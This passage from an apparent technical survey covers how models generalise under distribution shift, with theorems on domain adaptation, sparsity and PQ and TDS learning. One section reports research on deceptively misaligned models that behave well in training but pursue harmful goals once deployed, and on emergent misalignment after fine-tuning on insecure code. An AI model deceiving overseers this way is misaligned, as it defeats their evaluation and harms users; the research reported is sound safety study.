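The experiment compared three ways of training. The ordinary model was trained only on the training strings. The "adversarial" model was also trained on broken prompts, with completions that left the count of one letter ahead by one. The "oracle" model was also trained on broken prompts, but with completions that made the letter counts equal. In both cases, the extra training scored only the completions, so it did not train the models to produce the broken prompts themselves.

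| Training | Validation loss | Broken prompts completed with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Oracle | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The three losses differ slightly, and the oracle's is the lowest. But the ordinary and adversarial losses differ by less than each varies from run to run, so nobody could infer a difference between 43.7% and 0% from them.

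The adversarial and oracle models needed extra data, so they prove only that such models exist. The ordinary model is better evidence about normal training. Its training loss did not reward keeping the numbers equal after a broken prompt, but it did so almost half the time. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, though their chance baseline is easy to beat. It is 0%, the score of an untrained network, which has not learned to respond sensibly to any prompt. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) extended the test to further formal languages and to linear, recurrent and state-space models to study how architecture affects the result.

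### When every string has some probability

One objection is that in real text, unlike in strings of a's and b's, every string may have some small probability, because the web contains typing errors, jokes and random characters. The KL divergence would then be zero only if the model equalled the true distribution everywhere, so a model with zero divergence would have no freedom to differ from that distribution on any string.

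That is correct when the divergence is exactly zero, but no real model achieves this, so Reizinger and colleagues introduce ε-non-identifiability. A property of $p$, such as "adds long numbers correctly", is ε-non-identifiable if some distribution $q$ lacks it even though $\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] \le \varepsilon$.

A short calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose $q$ agrees with $p$ except in how it continues a certain kind of prompt. Let $\pi$ be the total probability of those prompts, and suppose that the wrong continuations cost at most $K$ nats each. Then

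$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] \le \pi K.$$

Suppose one web document in a billion contains a sum of two 100-digit numbers. One model adds them correctly, and another gives the right answer ten million times less probability, which makes its loss on that document about 16 nats higher. Its average loss is then higher by about $1.6 \times 10^{-8}$ nats per document. A test set of a million documents would probably contain no such sum, so the two models would get the same score.

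Reizinger and colleagues prove a result of this form for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its parameters. Given "Gandhi was Indian, Jefferson was American", for example, a model might infer that the task is to name nationalities. They start from an idealised text distribution for which earlier theorists had proved that in-context learning works. They then alter only the answers to prompts with $n$ examples, moving just enough probability from the best answer to the second best to make the second slightly more likely. The divergence on each altered prompt is little more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and the total probability of these prompts is at most $c^n$ for some $c$ below 1. If $c$ is one half, then with 30 examples the overall divergence is below $10^{-9}$ nats, but the altered model gets the answer wrong.

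As with the adversarial model, the proof shows that a bad model exists, not that training would find it. In practice, language models learn in context, even fairly small ones whose test loss is only near the optimum. Something in their training evidently keeps them from becoming the altered model.

### How much equally good models differ in practice

A more direct test is to train the same architecture on the same data several times, changing only the random numbers that set its initial parameters or the order of its examples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports such an experiment. Neither source of randomness affected accuracy on the training distribution, but on other inputs accuracy often varied by at least 10 percentage points between runs, and in the most extreme case by more than 90.

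Language models look steadier on standard benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares fifty pre-training runs across several model sizes. On four question-answering and text-completion tasks, accuracy at each size was mostly consistent across random seeds. The only two outliers had sudden spikes in their training loss, so ordinary monitoring would have caught them. But benchmark questions in plain English resemble much of the text on the web, so we would expect models with similar loss to score similarly on them.

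Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, examined where the agreement breaks down by measuring the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions converged sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens than on infrequent ones, and on function words such as "the" than on content words. This fits the calculation above, in which the loss constrains a model in proportion to how often each kind of text occurs. Later in training, the predictions of larger models converged again after a period of divergence, while those of the smallest never did, which is some evidence that scale reduces the disagreement.

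### Goodman's riddle

When several continuations fit the data, choosing the simplest is harder than it sounds, as the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1946. In Aaronson and colleagues' version of his argument, an object is "grue" if it is green until January 1, 2030, and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until that date and green afterwards. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The observations support "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts green emeralds after that date and the second predicts blue ones.

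Goodman answered the obvious objection, that grue is needlessly complicated because its definition mentions an arbitrary date, by arguing that this depends on the language we start from. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter", so to them "green" would be the word with the arbitrary date.

Aaronson and colleagues give a machine-learning version. Suppose a classifier learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel of every training photograph happens to be red. One function answers "cat" for cats and "dog" for dogs. Another does the same when the pixel is red but swaps the answers when it is yellow. Both functions fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent both about equally easily. The slide classifier that is right at three hospitals and gives opposite answers at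 a fourth has the same structure.

Nobody expects a real classifier to swap cats and dogs because of one pixel, but the classical theorem doesn't justify this expectation, since it applies equally to the function that swaps them and the one that doesn't. We need a reason why a learning algorithm would favour the second. A preference for short descriptions, as in the previous section's bounds, helps only after we have chosen a language in which to measure length, and Goodman's riddle is about this choice.

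### Choosing an extrapolation with in-distribution data

Developers usually choose between candidate models by their scores on held-out data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) ask whether choosing this way can identify the right behaviour beyond the range of the data.

The main example is the sine function between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Its degree-9 Taylor polynomial follows it closely there, with a typical difference of 0.0016. Further out the two diverge, and at $3\pi$ the sine is 0 while the polynomial is about 800.

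Suppose that one of two such functions produced the data, and that we have $n$ noisy observations from within the range. Let $\varepsilon_W$ be the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the functions there, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. Then for any method of choosing between them, the chance of a right choice in the less favourable of the two cases is at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon_W}{2\sigma}\right),$$

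where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. The proof considers the best possible method, which asks under which function the observations are more probable. Its success depends only on the sum of the squared differences at the observed points, and that sum averages at most $n\varepsilon_W^2$. Held-out tests and cross-validation, in which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, can't do better, because they use the same observations.

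With noise of 0.1 and 1,000 observations, the limit for the sine and the polynomial is about 60%, not much better than tossing a coin. With 100,000 observations it is over 99%, and the theorem no longer rules out anything of interest. Enough data will separate any two candidates that differ at all within the range, so the theorem does not show that in-distribution data can never reveal the right extrapolation. But if the candidates agree exactly within the range, as green and grue do before 2030, then $\varepsilon_W = 0$ and the limit stays at 50% however much data we collect.

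Standard methods can fail even where the theorem permits success. In 300 trials on data from the sine function, Aguilar and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between four ways of representing the input. It chose the periodic one in 244 trials and a polynomial in the other 56. They then tested the candidates on a narrow strip of data just outside the training range, which identified the periodic one every time. For a slide classifier, the equivalent would be to check a few labelled slides from another hospital. The method needs such data, and it assumes that the candidates start to diverge at the edge of the training range, so a strip of observations from early 2029 would not distinguish grue from green.

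The choice of input representation can change a model's error outside the training range without changing its error on the same-distribution test. A neural network given $x$ as its input had an error of 0.3% within the training range and 156% beyond it. The same architecture given $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ had an error of 0.3% in both places, though this was an easy case because those inputs already contain the answer.

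The tissue slides are a harder case. Aguilar and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on slides from three of the hospitals and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random tumour patch above a random normal one. The score was 0.998 on the training hospitals but averaged only 0.754 at another, where it varied considerably between random seeds. When they first converted all images to a common staining colour, the score at the new hospital rose to 0.984 and varied little between seeds. A simpler adjustment of each image's colours worked just as well, while a fixed random change of colours worsened performance. The two successful adjustments used knowledge that the training data did not provide, namely that colour differences between hospitals are irrelevant.

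### How this differs from "no free lunch"

The sine result may look like a case of David Wolpert's 1996 "no free lunch" theorem. Under this theorem, every learning algorithm has the same average accuracy on inputs outside the training set, when the average is taken over all possible labellings. In the addition modulo 5 example, every algorithm gets an average of one unseen cell in five right across all the tables that fit the three known answers, whether it has found the rule of addition or guesses at random.

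The theorem depends on treating all those tables as equally likely, and almost none of them has any pattern. Learning from examples becomes possible if we assume that nearby inputs tend to have similar labels, or that the true function is simple. Aguilar and colleagues point out that such assumptions don't resolve their case, because the sine and the polynomial are both smooth and both have short descriptions. Their theorem needs only these two candidates, not every possible function. Observations from beyond the range also separate the sine from the polynomial, whereas if the tables had no pattern, further observations would reveal nothing about the remaining cells.

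Some assumptions do separate the two functions, which makes the contrast less sharp. For example, no polynomial of degree 9 stays between fixed limits for all $x$, so anyone who knows that the true function does can rule the polynomial out. Aguilar and colleagues would count this as an assumption about the process behind the data, which they argue has to come from outside the data. Both theorems imply that a learner needs an inductive bias. The sine example shows that a bias good enough for new inputs within the training range may not be enough beyond it.

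### Use where the training data are thin

This matters because people also use models on inputs unlike those in the training data. The test loss weights each input by how often it occurs in that data, but each user sends a different mix. If one prompt in a billion resembles an open research problem, errors on such prompts hardly affect the test loss, yet a mathematician may send the model nothing else. Similarly, a stain that is rare in the training data may be on every slide that one hospital examines. Researchers disagree about how many kinds of input are still rare in the training data when it includes most of the public web.

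The safety version of the argument concerns a model's behaviour as well as its accuracy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, makes it in its research agenda. Its *Learning Theory* starts from the premise that training data determine a model's behaviour on only a narrow slice of inputs, and that inductive biases determine the rest. They come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the order of the data and how text is split into tokens. Some may lead the model to learn robust concepts, while others may lead it to rely on fragile shortcuts, leak private information or flatter the user.

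The worst case in the agenda has the same structure as grue. A deceptively misaligned model would behave just like a well-intentioned one throughout training and pursue harmful goals once in use, so no score on the training distribution could distinguish the two. This does not show that training is likely to produce such a model, and AISI lists the likelihood as an open question. AISI also says that most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures are after-the-fact accounts rather than theories that could have predicted them.

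Researchers have observed emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour broadly. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code without warning the user. Some of the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuning examples contained only code, so a model that wrote insecure code but otherwise behaved as before could also have fitted them. Testing the models on held-out coding tasks would have measured how well they had learned to write insecure code, but would not have revealed the change in their other answers.

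## Guarantees for one training and one test distribution

A guarantee for a test distribution that differs from the training distribution has to assume some link between the two. The simplest setting has one training distribution $D$ and one test distribution $D'$. The learner gets labelled examples from $D$. In domain adaptation, it also gets unlabelled examples from $D'$. For example, a new hospital may have many slides on which nobody has marked the tumours.

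### Covariate, label and concept shift

Under covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes, but the probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each label given the input stays the same. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19. A new staining colour is also covariate shift, as long as pathologists would give the same patch the same label at every hospital.

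Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. A filter for illegal images faces concept shift if a change in the law gives the same image a different label.

Under label shift, the proportions of the labels change, while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Tumour patches make up half of the labelled tissue-slide dataset but only about 5% of a whole slide. Label shift usually changes $p(y \mid x)$ too. If an ambiguous patch has a 50% chance of being tumour in the balanced dataset, a patch that looks the same has only a 5% chance in a whole slide. (Usage varies: Goldwasser and colleagues call a change in the labelling rule "label shift".)

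Covariate shift is a weaker assumption than it sounds, because it relates training and test labels only on inputs that occur under both distributions. If there are no such inputs, the assumption holds automatically and gives the learner no information about the test labels.

### Two functions that fit every red photo

The cat-and-dog classifier trained only on photos with a red top-left pixel is a good test case. Let $a$ be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and let $b$ be 0 if the pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. Half the photos show cats. The test photos come from the same source, except that their top-left pixel is always yellow.

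The true function is $a$ ("cat"). The rival function is $a \oplus b$ ("cat XOR colour"), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Photo | "Cat" | "Cat XOR colour" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, red pixel | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, red pixel | 0 | 0 |
| Cat, yellow pixel | 1 | 0 |
| Dog, yellow pixel | 0 | 1 |

On the test distribution, "cat" is always right and "cat XOR colour" is always wrong. For now, suppose that the hypothesis class contains only these two.

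### The weight ratio

Suppose first that 1% of the training photos had a yellow pixel. "Cat XOR colour" would be wrong on each of those, so its chance of fitting all $m$ training photos would be $0.99^m$, which falls below 1% at 459 photos. More data can therefore make up for a poor match between the distributions if everything common in the test distribution also appears at least occasionally in training.

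The weight ratio, from *Domain adaptation–can quantity compensate for quality?* (2012), measures how poor the match is. For an error level $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \inf_{E:\ \Pr_{D'}[E] \ge \varepsilon} \frac{\Pr_{D}[E]}{\Pr_{D'}[E]},$$

where $E$ can be any set of inputs. If $\rho(\varepsilon) = 0.01$, anything that makes up at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test is at least a hundredth as common in training.

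Aaronson and colleagues use this ratio to extend the classical theorem. Suppose a function's test error is at least $\varepsilon$. The inputs it gets wrong are then one of the sets $E$ in the definition, so its error on the training distribution is at least $\rho\varepsilon$. The classical proof now works with $\rho\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$, and the required number of examples becomes

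$$m \ge \frac{C \cdot \mathrm{VCdim}(H)}{\varepsilon\rho} \log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon\rho}.$$

To choose among $2^{100}$ rules with 5% error and 99% confidence, the papaya buyer needs about 1,480 papayas. A weight ratio of 0.1 raises this to about 14,800.

The definition excludes sets rarer than $\varepsilon$, so it allows for a small amount of novelty in the test data. If 3% of the test photos had a yellow pixel and no training photo did, $\rho(0.05)$ would be about 0.41, and the theorem would require roughly two and a half times as much data as the classical one. A classifier that got every photo with a yellow pixel wrong would incur only 3 percentage points of error on them, out of the 5 allowed.

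In the original example, though, yellow pixels have probability 1 in the test and 0 in training, so $\rho = 0$ and no number of photos is enough. The same happens when a model trained on sums of up to 15 digits is tested mostly on longer ones. Aaronson and colleagues expect many cases of practical interest to be like this.

### Discrepancy and joint error

The weight ratio takes account of every set of inputs, including sets that make no difference to any function in the class. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered only the sets on which two functions in the class disagree. Their measure of distance is equivalent to

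$$\mathrm{disc}(D, D') = \sup_{h, h' \in H} \left| \Pr_{D}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{D'}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|.$$

Estimating it requires inputs from both distributions but no labels. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the idea to other losses and called the result the discrepancy distance.

The labels enter through the joint error $\lambda$, the smallest sum of training-distribution and test-distribution error that a single function in the class can achieve:

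$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H} \left[ \varepsilon_D(h) + \varepsilon_{D'}(h) \right].$$

Suppose a developer trains a spam filter on some people's email and gives it to a new user. The joint error will be small if the users largely agree about what counts as spam and some filter in the class captures what they agree on. The bound, which holds for every $h$ in the class, is

$$\varepsilon_{D'}(h) \le \varepsilon_D(h) + \lambda + \mathrm{disc}(D, D').$$

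To prove it, let $h^*$ be the function with the smallest joint error. On a test input, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. The definition of discrepancy lets us replace their rate of disagreement on test inputs with their rate on training inputs, at a cost of at most $\mathrm{disc}$. On a training input, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Therefore

$$\begin{aligned}
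\varepsilon_{D'}(h) &\le \varepsilon_{D'}(h^*) + \Pr_{D'}[h \ne h^*] \\
&\le \varepsilon_{D'}(h^*) + \Pr_{D}[h \ne h^*] + \mathrm{disc} \\
&\le \varepsilon_{D'}(h^*) + \varepsilon_D(h^*) + \varepsilon_D(h) + \mathrm{disc},
\end{aligned}$$

and the first two terms of the last line add up to $\lambda$. (Estimating the discrepancy from samples adds a term that shrinks as the samples grow.)

For the photos, both functions have a training-distribution error of 0. The joint error is also 0, because "cat" is perfect on both distributions. But the two functions agree on every red photo and disagree on every yellow one, so the discrepancy is 1. The bound is therefore $0 + 0 + 1 = 1$, which is vacuous.

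The bound is exactly right for "cat XOR colour", which has a test error of 1. The bound for "cat" is equally high because all three terms are the same for both functions. If the class contained only functions that ignore the pixel, the discrepancy would be 0 and the bound would guarantee a perfect test score. Converting tissue slides to a common staining colour similarly removes a difference between hospitals that a classifier could otherwise use. Aaronson and colleagues think that, without such preparation, the discrepancy is almost never small enough in the cases people care about.

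A small discrepancy isn't enough by itself either. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) use an example with points on a line in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. Suppose 1,000 test points, all labelled 1, alternate with 1,000 training points, all labelled 0. The class contains every rule that answers 1 below some threshold and 0 from there on. Two such rules disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of test and training points, so the discrepancy is at most 0.001. But a rule that answers 0 everywhere fits the training data perfectly and gets every test point wrong. The bound still holds because the joint error is 0.999.

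### The impossibility result

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that, even under covariate shift, neither a small joint error nor a small discrepancy is enough on its own to guarantee that a learner succeeds, however it uses the unlabelled test inputs. In each case, for any learner and any amount of data, they construct distributions and a labelling that give the learner a test error of at least 50% with probability at least 50%.

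The photos show how the proof works when the joint error is small. Suppose the correct label is "cat" in one world and "cat XOR colour" in another. Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no photo occurs in both training and test. The joint error is 0 in both, because the class contains each world's true function. The learner sees the same labelled red photos and unlabelled yellow photos in both worlds. Any answer it gives on a yellow photo is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its test errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, and at least one is 50% or more.

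For a small discrepancy, the proof uses the alternating points. All the test points have the label 1 in one world and the label 0 in the other.

These are worst cases, and domain adaptation often works in practice. The theorem also covers only learners with no labelled test examples, and one labelled yellow photo would be enough to tell the two worlds apart.

The same paper examines reweighting, Mansour and colleagues' method of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The test inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1, and the learner again chooses from the threshold rules.

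Ordinary training picks a threshold of 0.7, which has the lowest error overall but outputs 0 on every test input. Reweighting emphasises training inputs above 0.9, so the learner outputs 1 on the test inputs instead. This cuts the test error from 100% to 0% if the test labels follow the training labels, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are reversed. The data available to the learner is the same in both cases. Reversing the labels breaks covariate shift in this simple version, but the paper restores it by alternating training and test points above 0.9.

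Stronger assumptions can make learning possible, but it can still require many examples. Ben-David and Urner showed in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the distributions are related, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled test inputs, and the number of labelled examples needed depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

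### Sparsity

The impossibility result does not rule out adding an assumption that favours "cat" over "cat XOR colour". Aaronson and colleagues propose sparsity, the assumption that each input consists of $n$ features and the true function depends on at most $k$ of them. If "animal" and "pixel colour" are features, "cat" depends on one feature and "cat XOR colour" depends on two. Sparsity also favours "green" over "grue", because "grue" depends on the date as well as the colour.

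Let $A$ be the set of features that the true function or the learned function uses, and suppose that these features have the same joint distribution in training and test. The theorem says that

$$m \ge C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon} \log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}$$

training examples are enough, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $k$-sparse function that fits them all to have test error at most $\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the functions available once we have fixed which $k$ features to use. The term $k\log n$ is the price of not knowing which features matter, since there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them. With 1,000 features and $k = 3$, it is about 21, and doubling the number of features adds only about 2.

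The proof is short. Whether the learned function agrees with the true one depends only on the features in $A$, so their rate of disagreement is the same in training and test. The classical theorem bounds that rate in training, and therefore in test too. The other features may change in any way, so this guarantee can hold even if no training input could occur in the test.

With $k = 1$, the theorem gives a useful guarantee for the photos. "Cat XOR colour" needs two features, so it is not in the class. A function of the pixel alone would give every red photo the same answer, so it could not fit the training labels. Only "cat" remains. The set $A$ contains just the animal, and half the photos in both training and test show cats, so the theorem applies even though every pixel has changed from red to yellow.

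With $k = 2$, the class also contains "cat XOR colour", which fits the training data. The true function still uses only the animal, whose distribution has not changed. If the theorem required the training and test distributions to match only on the features the true function uses, it would wrongly guarantee a low test error for "cat XOR colour". $A$ must therefore include the features the learned function uses. For "cat XOR colour", $A$ contains the pixel, whose distribution has changed, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

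The theorem still covers "cat" when $k = 2$, but it doesn't determine which of the two functions the algorithm will return. A user who gets "cat" can check that it ignores the pixel, but to know that the guarantee applies, the user must also know that the true function ignores it. If the correct label is instead "cat XOR colour", "cat" fits the training data just as well and fails the test.

The training and test distributions need not match exactly on $A$. If the weight ratio calculated on those features alone is at least $r$, the theorem holds with $r\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the sample bound. In the agnostic case, where there may be no perfect function, let $\mathrm{opt}$ be the lowest error a sparse function can achieve on the training distribution. With enough data, the test error of the best-fitting function is at most $(\mathrm{opt} + \lambda)/r + \varepsilon$. Here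 $A$ must cover the features of both the best-fitting function and the function with the smallest joint error.

Goodman's objection also applies to the choice of features. If the basic features were $u = a \oplus b$ and the pixel $b$, "cat XOR colour" would be $u$, a function of one feature, and "cat" would be $u \oplus b$, a function of two. Real photos have a related problem, because a camera records pixels and not an "animal" feature. Recognising a cat may take thousands of pixels, and a class that allows functions of thousands of pixels will usually also allow functions that use the top-left one.

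Aaronson and colleagues respond with subspace juntas. A $k$-subspace junta first computes $k$ weighted sums of the inputs and then applies some function $g$ to them:

$$f(x) = g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a matrix with $k$ rows. One row might measure the overall redness of a tissue slide, which depends on every pixel but is still a single number. The theorem carries over if training and test have the same distribution on the subspace spanned by the rows for the true function and the learned one. Rotating the coordinate axes makes no difference to this condition.

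This flexibility requires more data. The weights can take infinitely many values, so we can no longer count the ways to choose the features. The VC dimension may be infinite even if $g$ is a single fixed function. For example, let $g$ be 1 when the whole-number part of its input is odd and 0 when it is even. We can choose the direction of the weights so that the binary digits of one number encode any list of labels, and $g$ returns a different digit at each of the points 2, 4, 8 and so on.

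If $g$ instead combines a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, as many common neural networks do when used as classifiers, the VC dimension is finite. But the dominant term is roughly $kn$ rather than $k \log n$. For $k = 3$ and 1,000 inputs, that is 3,000 rather than 21. Some growth in proportion to $n$ is unavoidable.

Subspace juntas resolve the objection only for linear changes of features. In ordinary arithmetic, $a \oplus b = a + b - 2ab$, which is not a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$. So "cat" is still the more complicated function for someone who starts from Goodman-like features such as $u$.

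Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data. They trained a linear classifier on 2024 records from California to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on records from Texas. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 input columns the classifier used. On held-out Californians, accuracy was about 87.5% with 102 columns and 87.6% with 702. In Texas, accuracy peaked at 86.8% with 102 columns and fell to 77.3% with 702.

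This fits the theory but doesn't test the theorem, since nobody knows which columns the true function uses. The researchers compared the distribution of each column separately, but the theorem concerns the joint distribution of the columns. Most of the decline came after the classifier already used more than 600 columns. Relaxing the penalty also allows larger weights, so the number of columns may not explain the whole effect.

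### Learners that may refuse

The theorems so far require every function that fits the training data to do well on the test. Another approach lets the learner decline to answer. In PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced, the learner uses labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs to choose a classifier $h$ and a set $S$ of inputs that it is willing to classify. It rejects everything else. With $f$ as the true function, the requirement is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

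$$\Pr_{D}[x \notin S] + \Pr_{D'}[x \in S \text{ and } h(x) \ne f(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

The learner must answer almost all inputs from the training distribution and make few errors on test inputs. The number of test inputs it may reject has no fixed limit, because the right number depends on the shift. The share of test inputs it rejects is at most the share of training inputs it rejects plus the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set. When the supports don't overlap, this distance is 1 and the learner may reject every test input.

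Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a classifier $h$. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with $h$ on the training inputs but often disagrees with it on the test inputs, rejects the inputs where they differ, and repeats. In the photo example, it finds whichever of the two functions $h$ is not and rejects every yellow photo. It makes no mistakes on the test photos because it classifies none of them, even if $h$ was "cat". If half the test photos were red, it would classify those and reject the rest.

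The unlabelled test inputs are essential. If a spammer finds one image that a filter misclassifies, the spammer can send it thousands of times, and a filter whose rejection rule was fixed in advance cannot stop it. Rejectron can detect the sudden cluster in the test inputs. In a small experiment on handwriting, the researchers trained a variant of the algorithm on lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It classified accurately and rejected mostly capitals.

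In the PQ model, the error rate is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ instead of the classical $d/n$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $n$ the number of examples, and no algorithm can do substantially better. For papaya rules with $d = 4$ and 40,000 examples, the error rate is 1% instead of 0.01%, ignoring constants and logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when it would mainly reject examples from one group of people. Commercial systems that infer gender from faces, for example, have been highly inaccurate for dark-skinned people. In such cases they recommend collecting more diverse data, or sometimes not using machine learning.

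Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject a whole test set instead of single inputs. A learner in this model, known as a TDS learner, either accepts and returns a classifier or rejects. When the training labels come from a function in the class that also gives the correct test labels, it must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

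- soundness: if it accepts, its classifier has test error at most $\varepsilon$;
- completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it accepts.

Without completeness, a learner could satisfy the definition by always rejecting. Any classifier has an error of at least 50% in one of the two worlds of the impossibility proof, so a sound learner accepts the yellow photos with probability at most $2\delta$.

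One algorithm for this model calculates the average of each feature over the test inputs, then the average of each product of two features, and so on up to products of some fixed number of features. If any of these averages differs noticeably from its training value, the algorithm rejects the test inputs. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier. It rejects the photos at the first step, because the average pixel value has moved from 0 to 1.

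Completeness requires acceptance only when the training and test distributions are identical, so a TDS learner may also reject harmless shifts. This algorithm would reject the yellow photos even if every function in the class ignored the pixel.

The main advantage of TDS learning over the discrepancy bound is computing time. All known methods of computing discrepancy take exponential time even for halfspaces, which are classifiers that label inputs positive on one side of a flat boundary and negative on the other. Klivans and colleagues found much faster TDS learners for halfspaces when the training inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, with no assumption about the test inputs.

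Some such assumption about the training inputs seems to be necessary. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that when the training distribution is arbitrary, an efficient TDS learner for a class can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. Earlier work had shown the converse. A TDS learner that rejects has detected some difference between the training and test inputs. Their method uses such differences to divide the inputs into regions and rejects only the regions that consist mainly of test inputs.

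Earlier results on PQ learning then imply that an efficient TDS learner for halfspaces with arbitrary training inputs would also solve a long-standing open problem about learning logical formulas. This difficulty disappears if the learner can request the labels of inputs it chooses before seeing the test set.

### Shift multiaccuracy

When no function in the class is perfect, the usual definition of TDS learning requires a test error of at most $\lambda + \mathrm{opt} + \varepsilon$. Suppose that $\mathrm{opt}$, the lowest error in the class on the training distribution, is 10%, and that there is no shift. The joint error $\lambda$ adds the training and test errors, which are both 10%, so $\lambda$ is 20% and the bound is 30% plus $\varepsilon$. Classical agnostic learning achieves 10% plus $\varepsilon$. The usual definition therefore doesn't reduce to the classical theory when there is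 no shift, which a theory of distribution shift should do.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, replaces the soundness condition. The shift multiaccuracy error of a classifier $h$ is

$$\mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \sup_{f \in H} \left( \Pr_{D'}[h(x) \ne f(x)] - \Pr_{D}[y \ne f(x)] \right),$$

and a learner that accepts must keep it below $\varepsilon$. For every function $f$ in the class, $h$ may then disagree with $f$ on the test inputs at most about as often as $f$ is wrong in training. The definition doesn't involve any test labels.

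Let $h^*$ again be the function with the smallest joint error. Then

$$\varepsilon_{D'}(h) \le \varepsilon_{D'}(h^*) + \Pr_{D'}[h \ne h^*] \le \varepsilon_{D'}(h^*) + \varepsilon_D(h^*) + \mathrm{SMAE}(h) = \lambda + \mathrm{SMAE}(h).$$

The proof of the discrepancy bound compares $h$ with $h^*$ on training inputs, which introduces the error of $h$ on the training distribution. Stavropoulos directly bounds the disagreement between $h$ and $h^*$ on test inputs, so the term $\mathrm{opt}$ disappears and the guarantee becomes $\lambda + \varepsilon$.

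Without shift, this is still 20% plus $\varepsilon$ in the example, and reaching 10% takes another step. If the class contains the opposite of each of its functions, the new condition requires $h$ to disagree with every function in the class about as often as the true labels do. This property is called multiaccuracy and is also used in research on algorithmic fairness. Stavropoulos cites a recent proof that an efficient algorithm for finding multiaccurate classifiers can be converted into an efficient agnostic learner, whose error is at most $\mathrm{opt}$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The new definition thus recovers agnostic learning with some loss of precision. TDS learning in this sense is also at least as hard as agnostic learning, so known limits on the speed of agnostic learners apply to it too.

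For the photos, "cat" and "cat XOR colour" both have zero training error, so $h$ would have to agree with both of them on almost every yellow photo. They give opposite answers on those photos, so the shift multiaccuracy error is at least 1/2 and the learner must reject. A classifier that tosses a coin on yellow photos has a shift multiaccuracy error of exactly 1/2. Since $\lambda = 0$, the inequality limits its test error to 1/2 in either world, which is better than the vacuous bound of 1 but no better than guessing.

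### Smooth functions

Some guarantees for numerical prediction instead assume that the target function is smooth. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, point out that the usual bounds in this area add a penalty for the distance between the distributions. If training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 in each of $d$ dimensions and the test range extends to $1 + \delta$, a common penalty is about $\delta\sqrt{d}$. Adding training data does not reduce this penalty, though in experiments the test error often keeps falling.

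The guarantee covers bounded holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to have a convergent power series around every point of a suitable region. The functions must also depend less and less on later coordinates. The training inputs are uniform between $-1$ and 1 in every coordinate, and the test inputs may have any distribution inside a larger box, even one wholly outside the training range. With noise-free data and $m$ examples, the largest error falls roughly as $m^{1-1/p}$, where $p$ is between 0 and 1. For $p = 1/2$, ten times as much data cuts the error to about a tenth. A larger box or a smaller $p$ requires a smoother function.

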